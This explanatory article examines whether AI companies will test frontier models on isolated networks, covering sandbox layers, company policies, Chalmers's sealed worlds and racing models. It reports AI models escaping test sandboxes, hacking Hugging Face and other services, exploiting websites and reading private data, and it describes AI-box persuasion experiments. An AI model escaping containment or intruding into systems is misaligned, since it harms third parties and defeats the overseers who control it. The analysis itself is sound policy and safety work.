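# Would AI companies test powerful systems on closed networks first? Company practice, public pressure and precedents

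## What it means to test a powerful model on a closed network

A closed network is a group of computers that hardware or software keeps cut off from the internet. Testing an AI model on one means letting the model act, and possibly go wrong, where its actions cannot reach anyone else's systems. The practice matters most for frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies build these, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People disagree about whether such companies will isolate a powerful new model before connecting or releasing it, and about what would make them do so.

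When models only wrote text, it mattered less whether a test network was closed, because a bad reply in a test harmed nobody outside it. Many frontier models now also work as agents, taking many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that goes wrong during a test can affect a real computer. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

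### From training to release

A model first trains on text and other data that the developer has already collected and stored, so it needs no network connection at this stage. Later, in reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks and rewards it for completing them. Some of these tasks introduce network connections. A model that will browse the web for customers has to practise on web pages, and a programming task usually requires software packages, which programmers tend to download as they need them.

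InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) relays a September 2026 post by an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, who explained that training runs draw on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, alter and test the environments in which models train. The engineer was answering critics, who replied to nearly every post the engineer made with five to ten messages telling OpenAI to just unplug the models.

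OpenAI has done roughly this for frontier training. In October 2026 it announced that it had removed live internet access from that training and built an offline web copy, a store of saved and simulated pages that models use instead. Models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there, according to the company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

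An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, evaluators usually send prompts that ask for dangerous or misleading material and check whether the model refuses, while "red teams" deliberately try to get round its safeguards. Companies do much of this work in-house, and they repeat it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and describes evaluations during training, before deployment and afterwards.

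Whether an evaluation needs the internet depends on the test. A set of written questions needs no connection, but an agent's task may need web search or extra software. In the July test, OpenAI had left its models a very limited network connection so that they could install software, according to Gold's *What went wrong* for CNN. People must also be able to reach the model, which is separate from the model's own access to the internet. Outside evaluators work remotely, often through a single access point, shared with other testers, that limits how much they can run, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A developer can in principle let the testers' prompts in and block everything the model might send elsewhere, but it has to secure each connection it allows.

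Next comes internal use, when the company's own staff work with the model before any release. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each used this way for months. The model is normally connected at this stage, because it needs access to the same material as the programmers and researchers it helps. OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet, the workplace chat service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (November 2026). A model may therefore have wider access during internal use than it had in any of its tests.

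A company can also restrict or stage the release itself. Restricted access means release to selected users only, for instance to security firms that can find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same model. AI Frontiers calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer". Companies differ over how many users should get this access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* (April 2026) rejects both unrestricted release of strong hacking capabilities and confining them to a small number of organisations. A staged release gives access in steps, to more people or with more capability, with a check between steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence in which a model moves from research to internal deployment to external deployment and needs a safety review to advance.

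General release makes network access part of the product. Customers use the internet to reach the model, which runs in a cloud data centre, and many want it to browse, send messages and run applications. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run them anywhere, and the developer cannot undo the release.

Isolation matters most early in development. OpenAI writes that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when the model's behavior is less certain, and that alignment (the model's disposition to act as its developers intend) and system-level controls matter more as access widens. This order makes sense only if the early isolation is effective and the later reliance on alignment is justified.

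### From a sandbox to an air gap

A test environment, or sandbox, is a confined computer system in which a model can act without affecting anything outside it. The word causes confusion in policy debates because it can also mean a *regulatory* sandbox. This is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets a firm try out a new product under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed and often with real customers. The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes. A firm can take part in one while its system is online, and it doesn't need to take part to test a system on an isolated machine.

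Technical isolation comes in degrees, and developers usually nest one inside another.

| Degree | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | A program's use of files, commands and connections beyond those the developer permits | Little; software firms use sandboxes routinely |
| Virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) | Direct contact with the underlying machine and with other work on it | Some speed and set-up time |
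| Filtered network | All connections except a few approved ones, such as one to a store of software packages | Staff must review and watch every exception |
| Closed network | Every open route to the internet | The developer must keep its own copies of packages, data and web pages |
| Air gap | Every physical or wireless link to any other network | People and files must travel to the machines |

OpenAI describes a frontier-training system with three of these parts. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster of machines off from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that these layers are nested so that one compromised task or supporting service should not by itself open a way out.

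A mistake in the settings can open a network that software is supposed to keep closed. OpenAI disclosed that its testing partner Irregular told the models in an evaluation that they had no internet access, when a configuration mistake had given them access. Even without such a mistake, standard network restrictions may no longer be sufficient for models with the strongest hacking skills, and tests of those models may need a fully cordoned-off environment, according to the cybersecurity experts who spoke to Alspach for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*.

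An air gap removes the dependence on network settings but makes work much harder. Local AI Master's *Air Gapped AI Deployment*, a how-to guide for administrators, covers some of the tedious tasks, including keeping offline copies of software packages, checking a model's files for tampering and carrying updates in by hand. The burden is greater for research staff, who are used to running experiments from anywhere. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gold that more aggressive isolation might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into its network. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said in remarks relayed by InfoCom that companies would in effect have to install research teams inside the data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. AI Frontiers adds that air-gapped networks could slow development and make it harder to attract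 staff who are used to Silicon Valley's open culture.

No frontier developer appears to have completely isolated all its work. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that complete isolation is not feasible for now because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections. In late 2026, the practical debate is mostly about networks closed by software and how much of a company's work happens inside them.

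### Why the test environment is often the main barrier

A released model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and often has separate filters that block them. Evaluators frequently turn these safeguards down or off to find out what the model could do for someone who got past them. If the model refuses to attempt a hacking exercise, the evaluator can't tell how capable it is of hacking. METR found a shared intention in company policies to run evaluations so that they do not underestimate a model's full capabilities, and underestimation is very likely when the model declines the task.

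OpenAI therefore reduced the cyber safeguards on both models in the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Other companies do the same, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* noted, and the public versions have stronger safeguards. Sometimes a model has fewer safeguards to begin with. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training.

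A model under test can be more dangerous than the same model in a customer's hands, so the test environment has to contain the added risk. Monitoring can serve as another barrier, in which a second system watches what the model does and alerts people who can stop it, though it detects trouble that isolation is supposed to prevent. ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face*, a commentary on the incident, therefore goes a little too far in calling the test environment "the only wall left". But before the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, and estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored runs.

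### Three questions hidden in one

The question "Do AI companies test their models first?" can mean at least three things, and the answer for a given company may depend on which one is meant.

AI companies have long tested models before release, but the amount of testing can vary widely. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red-teamers worked with successive versions for several months, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that independent evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days.

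A company can test a model before release without isolating it. The July test took place before release and inside a sandbox, but the sandbox had a network connection. Even Anthropic, which takes testing seriously, restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations only in October 2026, after it found that Claude models had exploited flaws in real websites. It moved some public evaluations offline and discontinued others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

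It matters whether a company tests a model before using it internally. A company could run a thorough, fully sealed evaluation a week before launch, after its own staff had spent months using the model on internal systems. Outside scrutiny has done little to close this gap. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, observes in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that third-party evaluations have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, while the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. It recommends placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

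Company rules have also tended to apply at release. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. At the "High" level, OpenAI committed not to deploy a model until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It required safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, where they applied whatever its plans for release. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted to go well beyond the older practice of testing a finished product. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

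### Three views, and where they part

One view is that companies will isolate powerful systems first, because careful engineers already do this with risky software and an accident would hurt the company itself. Another is that companies will keep systems connected because of competition and cost, whatever they say about caution, unless rivals have to bear the same burden. A third is that a closed test before release, even a well-run one, is not enough, because it leaves out internal use and may not show how a model behaves outside the test.

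They disagree partly about what companies do when nobody forces them. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, which supports the optimists. It also describes a debate within the industry about moving some cyber tests online, because a sealed test may not show what a model can do against real systems. Anthropic and OpenAI announced restrictions on live internet access about two weeks apart in October 2026, though OpenAI had already taken frontier training off the live internet by 20 September, when a model found a way out of the offline web copy, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat. These restrictions are hard to count for either side. They look like voluntary caution, since no law is known to have forced either company, but both acted after their models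 had got into other people's computers.

They also disagree about whether isolation works against a model that is good at finding flaws in the software that contains it. OpenAI's conclusion from July was that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. In October, however, it said that training and "most evaluation" do not require the live internet, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). Both statements can be true if most of the expense came from building the closed system and working inside it is tolerable afterwards. Adler doubted whether the gain in safety would justify the burden on a company that alone took the stricter step of cutting off whole data centres.

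Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to go without security controls unless their competitors have them too. If he is right, prudence alone will not lead many companies to isolate the models they test, and wider adoption will depend largely on whether accidents, public pressure or law can move several companies at once.

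## The case that companies will isolate powerful systems first

Cappos treats security as a cost that a company will avoid if it can. A more optimistic view is that people who build complicated machines test them before relying on them, and that a company that skips the testing will mostly hurt itself. The best-known statements of this view come from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, though neither was writing about closed networks. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed sealed test environments in some detail, but he didn't predict that anyone would use them. A full case that companies will isolate powerful systems first has to combine Pinker's and LeCun's claims about engineers with Chalmers's proposal and an argument about what companies stand to lose.

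### Testing as ordinary engineering

Pinker made the argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). In *We’re told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from the book, he writes that AI is like any other technology, "tested before it is implemented, and constantly tweaked for efficacy and safety". He was answering a thought experiment in which engineers give an AI a single goal, such as making paper clips, and it pursues the goal so literally that it destroys everything else. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they depend on people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe without testing".

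Pinker repeated the point in a reply to critics, *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True. He argued that engineers would include safeguards anyway, writing that "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." In his view, people who spread fear about AI imagine a technology without obvious safeguards and then announce that it must have them.

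LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared AI to aircraft in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He imagined someone in 1960 proposing to build the first transatlantic jet, skip the testing, put a thousand people on board and hope that it didn't blow up. Nobody would do this, and LeCun thinks nobody will simply switch on a superintelligent system either. Airliners became very safe through decades of fine tuning, and he expects AI to follow the same course.

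He also thinks it is too early to ask for the details. In remarks that TechSpot relayed from the BBC, he compared the question to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said progress would be gradual, perhaps passing through an AI as powerful as a rat's brain, and that the system would still run in a data centre with an off switch. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that if developers find a design is unsafe, "you just don't build it".

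Both men say that developers will test their systems, but neither says that they will do so on a closed network, and LeCun told the BBC that keeping AI research "under lock and key" would be a huge mistake. His safety plan concerns the system's design. Developers would hard-wire objectives into it so that it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He does not rely entirely on companies' good sense either. In later remarks summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he credits airplane safety to both careful engineering and regulation.

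To get from testing to isolation, the argument must also assume that a careful engineer contains any test that could hurt bystanders if it failed. This seems reasonable, since engine makers run a new engine on a test stand before bolting it to a wing, and researchers routinely study computer viruses on isolated machines.

Some of Pinker's confidence came from a picture of AI that is now out of date. In 2018 he knew of no project to build an artificial general intelligence, and he thought such a system would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. Developers have since given models browsers, command lines and network connections, so a frontier agent is isolated only if someone builds a closed environment for it.

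### Chalmers's sealed worlds

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers considered how people could stay safe if AI systems began to design more intelligent successors, which might then do the same. He suggested creating these systems inside simulated worlds, an idea he had already presented in a talk covered by dw2blog's *The leakproof singularity* (2009). A system could act freely there without affecting our world, and researchers could watch it in many different environments before deciding whether to give it more access.

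The simulated world must contain no action that lets the system leave, a rule Chalmers shortened to "no red pills", after the pill in *The Matrix* that lets people leave a simulation. Researchers must also keep information about themselves out of it, because a system that understood human psychology could work out how to talk them into releasing it. They should avoid talking to it and leave as few signs as possible that anyone designed its world. If the system seems benign, the researchers lift the barriers in stages, first allowing limited communication and later giving it access to the physical world and its own code. If it doesn't, they can leave it where it is, or slow the simulation down while they work on other systems.

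Chalmers wrote that a superintelligence that wanted to escape a sealed world almost certainly would. He considered a perfectly sealed world impossible, or at least pointless, because observing it lets some information out. He defended sealing off earlier and weaker systems, which should allow at least an initial period of safe observation. He was also unsure that anyone could impose such constraints, because commercial, intellectual and military competition might push developers to ignore them. His paper is a good argument for isolating powerful systems first, but fairly weak evidence that companies will do so.

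An offline copy of the web resembles Chalmers's simulated world, since a model can browse and act in it without affecting real websites. But his scheme also limits what information reaches the system, and developers already train language models on huge amounts of human writing. Chalmers specifically warned that such material would let a superintelligence model our psychology. Developers can still try to control what information gets out, but a language model already knows a great deal about people before its first test.

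### What a company stands to lose

Even a company that didn't care about harming the public would have reasons to isolate a dangerous model. Anthropic described many of them in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Liability gives companies one reason to isolate powerful systems first. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors agents could cause harm while acting for users and expose the company to large and unpredictable legal claims. An agent may work for hours or days, and it could delete data, break into other systems or complete financial transactions before anyone can intervene.

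Companies also have a reputational reason to isolate powerful systems first. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had intruded into third-party systems. In one case, a model gained administrator access, changed system settings and read an individual's private information. Anthropic warned that such actions could damage its brand and financial results, and that alarming behavior by a model could bring public concern and lawsuits even if it harmed nobody. Customers have particular reason to care because many are deciding whether to give the company's agents access to their own files and accounts.

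Someone could also steal the model itself. Anthropic named states, state-sponsored hackers and its own insiders as threats to its proprietary data, and said someone might get a job there under a false identity. A network that blocks unapproved outgoing traffic makes it harder for a thief to copy a model out, and it can also protect outsiders from the model.

A stock market listing gives an AI company more reason to avoid a bad incident, because one can reduce its market value by a lot in an afternoon. CBS News puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion.

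The prospectus is better evidence that these risks exist than that they change what a company does. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. After a close reading, the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic also already faced the risk of lawsuits and damage to its reputation when those four models got into other people's systems, and that risk did not prevent the incidents.

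Self-interest also gives a company reason to prevent only the harm that affects the company itself. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing says little about risks to everyone else. It does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a company can lose no more than everything it owns, and a catastrophe on that scale would do far more harm to other people. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on preventing one.

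### Isolation against thieves

Fear of theft led one company to isolate its systems, at least in part, well before the accidents of 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) proposes ways to protect model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would want to copy. It mentions air gaps as an often-cited security measure and grants that cutting off a network is a powerful control, but calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that underplays the compromises involved when a system is inherently connected.

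OpenAI saw model weights as difficult to isolate because they are useful mainly when they are online. A cryptocurrency "cold wallet" can stay off the internet, but customers need to reach a model and researchers need to train it. Even an isolated computer needs managing, and whoever manages it needs access. OpenAI therefore proposed "flexible network isolation", which would let AI systems work while separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. It thought this might suit the most sensitive work but would not suit tools that face the internet.

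A month later, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the company's existing research environment, which blocks outgoing connections by default and permits traffic only to a short list of approved destinations. Some higher-risk tasks run inside an additional layer of isolation. OpenAI allowed exceptions, with other controls to compensate, because research requires flexibility.

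These controls are probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, because OpenAI adopted them two years before its models attacked Hugging Face, without a similar accident to prompt it. But OpenAI was worried about a person stealing a model. A short list of approved connections is a sensible answer to that threat, though it is less reassuring when the model inside is good at hacking. OpenAI had left a limited connection open in the July test too.

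### The order of events in 2026

If the optimists are right, every leading company will isolate its powerful systems before an accident forces it to, and will keep them isolated after public attention has moved on.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided to go offline only after intrusions by their own models. Hugging Face reported the attack involving OpenAI's models on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed their part in it five days later, according to The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Both companies' decisions to go offline came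 after these steps.

OpenAI seems to have been warned as well. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the employees, executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and added no security protocols. The reported reply suggests that executives put the release date ahead of the kind of prudence that Pinker and LeCun take for granted. But the emails were about monitoring, so they don't show that anyone proposed a closed network and was refused.

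One episode fits their view better. OpenAI announced stricter rules in August partly because internal evaluations indicated that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking capability, SecurityWeek reports. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Here a test result helped change the company's behavior, though it's hard to know how strongly OpenAI would have reacted without the attack a few weeks earlier.

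It is too early to judge whether every leading company will adopt isolation, or whether the practice will last. The announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic don't show how other developers test, the restrictions are only months old, and the public is still paying attention.

Defenders of the view can reply that engineering works by learning from small accidents. LeCun has written that turbojets, cars and rockets become reliable through continuous refinement, and that nobody simply "solves" their safety. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the attack on Hugging Face as serious but limited in its immediate consequences. Within about two months OpenAI had moved its frontier training off the live internet, which is a quick response to a first major failure by the standards of most industries.

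History gives this reply some support, but many people were harmed before safety improved. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety whose only problem was that people had to die first. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost their hands. Over the twentieth century people came to demand more care in advance, so new drugs are now tested before they are sold. In a similar correction to LeCun's interview, TIME's editors noted that the trial and error behind modern aviation safety killed thousands of passengers.

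LeCun's aircraft comparison also doesn't match the OpenAI case. His imaginary jet endangers a thousand people because someone loads them on board before testing it. OpenAI was testing its models before release, as Pinker said developers would, and the test itself caused the damage.

The reply works only if the early accidents stay small. Booth points out that similar behavior inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio responded to the attack by calling for prevention instead of "attempting to clean up the damage after the fact". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to treating such incidents as unavoidable and sees them as a foreseeable result of underinvestment in containment and testing. The Times report supports her, because it says the company's own staff had pointed out a weakness, so the company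 didn't need an accident to discover it.

The reply also narrows the claim, from companies will isolate powerful systems first to companies will isolate them soon after a mishap small enough to survive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic moved in that direction in 2026.

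## The case that competition and cost will keep systems connected

Sceptics conclude from 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic left their models connected for as long as that was useful and had few drawbacks, and disconnected them only after accidents had made the drawbacks serious. Even a careful manager may keep a model online if disconnecting it means falling behind a rival that stays connected.

### Online from the start

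In early 2023 Microsoft built an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT plug-ins that let it browse the web. That April the physicist Max Tegmark complained in a TIME essay that the industry had already done four things safety researchers had long advised against: teaching a powerful AI to write code, connecting it to the internet, letting outside programmers build on it and starting an arms race.

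Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued for years that nobody could safely keep such a system in a sealed box. In role-playing experiments, he played the AI and used only text to persuade some of his opponents to let him out. He has since complained that the debate assumed developers would be more cautious than they were, because they connected their models without trying a box first.

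The models of 2023 were poor at hacking, so connecting them to the internet was fairly low-risk. Companies' decision to do so is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a model they knew to be dangerous. But they then built products that relied on the connection, and because each new model was only slightly stronger than the one it replaced, no single upgrade was an obvious moment to disconnect.

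Researchers also value the connection because an agent that repairs software or books travel has to cope with changing pages, failed logins and newly updated packages. The live internet supplies all of this for free, while a stored copy stays the same until someone refreshes it. *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that nobody knows yet how models trained on OpenAI's offline web copy will compare with models trained on the real web. Interest in realistic testing also continued after the summer's accidents. In late August, the debate Insurance Journal described about moving some cyber tests online was still going on.

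### What isolation costs

Steven Adler told Fortune in October 2026 that moving research teams into data centres would be like a tax that a company imposed on itself alone. If every developer moved its teams, all of them would work more slowly, but none would fall behind the others.

The delay from testing on a closed network may also compound, because companies use their models to build the next ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi, discusses complaints about Anthropic, including one about its claim that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI development work. A company that confines its newest model until testing is complete has to do without the model's help in the meantime, so its next model will probably be late as well.

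Some of the cost recurs, because researchers keep changing the training environments and someone has to bring each new tool onto the closed network and check it. So even after OpenAI has paid for its offline system, a rival that lets researchers download what they want keeps some advantage.

Stella Biderman, who leads the non-profit research group EleutherAI, has called for air-gapped networks but expects companies won't pay for them "until they're forced to", according to ZURB, which cites TechCrunch.

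In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?*, Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, says that the industry knew its models could break out and still didn't take basic measures to prevent it. The interview describes frontier labs with the security culture of a "grad student lab", where people work sixty hours a week in a race to ship. His account only partly supports an argument from cost, because basic measures are often cheap. Hurry may explain more than expense does, though competition is a large part of why people hurry. The rush has also cut into testing, since independent evaluators now get less time with a model before launch.

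### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models mathematically how this pressure affects a group of rivals.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Each unit of safety therefore reduces a team's speed by one unit.

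The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' caution makes no difference at this point, because they haven't built anything.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

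Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little makes a team slightly more likely to win, but it also increases the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The safety level there is μ/(*en*), or 1 if μ/(*en*) is greater than 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, safety falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. A careful team is unlikely to win a crowded race, so it gives up less by taking risks.

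Competition becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak realizes it can win only by taking risks. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead over the runner-up, the more precautions it has to cut to stay ahead.

When μ = 2, capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With that value and *e* = 1, the report's formulas give the following chances of disaster.

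| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

An extra team can sometimes reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. The new competitor makes it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams don't need to take risks.

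Less enmity between teams always helps. Halving it in the two-team race lowers the 33 per cent figure to 19 per cent and the 42 per cent figure to 23 per cent. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. The result about information is harder to act on, because a team that hides its progress also gives its rivals less reason to trust it. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that publicising the result might encourage secrecy.

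Isolation fits the model fairly well as a precaution that takes time, but two of its assumptions look doubtful for the events of 2026. One is that caution always slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objected that a team may need some safety just to be effective in the real world. OpenAI's experience in September supports this, because weak isolation also delayed its work. A model got online through a configuration mistake on the 20th, and OpenAI stopped training for the rest of the month to develop and test new safeguards, according to InfoCom.

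The other doubtful assumption is that only the winner's caution matters. A model can break out during a test at a company in last place, so every developer's precautions matter, and each new developer is another possible source of an accident even if it never comes near the lead.

### An invented example with two companies

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows what could change a company's choice. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to isolate their models or connect them. A higher number means a better result for the company. *L* is the company's own expected loss from an accident, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by what the company would lose from it.

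| | B isolates | B connects |
|---|---|---|
| **A isolates** | 4 each | A gets 1, B gets 8 − *L* |
| **A connects** | A gets 8 − *L*, B gets 1 | 5 − *L* each |

If B isolates, A gets 4 by isolating and 8 − *L* by connecting. If B connects, A gets 1 by isolating and 5 − *L* by connecting. In both cases connecting is better for A as long as *L* is below 4, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B.

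If *L* = 2, both companies connect and get 3 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had isolated. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that isolates by itself drops from 3 to 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it holds whenever *L* is between 1 and 4. Both companies could therefore prefer that everyone isolate and still keep their own models connected.

When *L* is below 1, both companies do better if all systems are connected than if all are isolated. The public may not be better off, because *L* leaves out harm to others that the company doesn't have to pay for. When *L* is above 4, each company does better by isolating, whatever the other does.

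Liability, public anger and law all affect the choice by raising *L*. A court can make the company pay for damage to strangers, customers can leave after a break-in, and a regulator can fine the company for connecting a dangerous model even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Even without these pressures, *L* rises as models become better at hacking, because an accident becomes more likely and probably more serious.

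*L* has to rise for both companies, though. Suppose that A faces strict liability, so its *L* is 5, while B works under weaker rules and its *L* is only 2. A will isolate its models and B will keep its models online, leaving A with 1 and B with 6. Adler and Cappos worry about this situation, and it gives a cautious company a good reason to want rules that bind its rivals too.

Governments can face the same competitive pressure. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that America was in a global AI race and would depart from its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was objecting to limits on who could use the models, but the same argument would apply to compulsory isolation if it slowed American companies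 and not foreign ones. That argument didn't stop the White House from asking for the delay, and OpenAI released the model in stages.

### Promises with exceptions for rivals

Both companies' safety rules include an exception that covers what the company will do when a precaution puts it at a competitive disadvantage. Neither exception mentions closed networks.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in an area of capability if another developer released a system with High or Critical capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

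OpenAI argued that once a rival has released a dangerous system, the world is already less safe and OpenAI's own restraint can do less about it. This is reasonable when anyone could use the rival's product to cause the same harm. It is much less convincing for a test environment, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make it any safer for OpenAI's models to break into someone's servers. The promise to remain more careful than the rival is also a fairly low standard if the rival is very careless. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

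In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic said it "cannot" commit to certain practices unilaterally. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* calls this a word game and says "will not" would be more accurate. Transformer is right about the word, since in the example Anthropic could isolate alone and accept a 1, but doing so would put the company at a real disadvantage. Transformer also points out that such pledges were supposed to help governments hold every company to a minimum standard, which governments hadn't done.

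Anthropic also argues that a careful company needs to stay near the front to have any influence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whose criticisms Zvi reproduces, cites an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". This argument has some merit, because a company that falls far behind can't set an example that its rivals need to follow. But any company in the race can use it against any precaution that takes time, and it is most persuasive when the race is close.

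Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or time, including delaying its model Mythos, filtering biological content very aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. The list is evidence against the view that competitive pressure always prevails. It doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a loss large enough to cost it its place among the leading companies, which is the case the new policy exempts.

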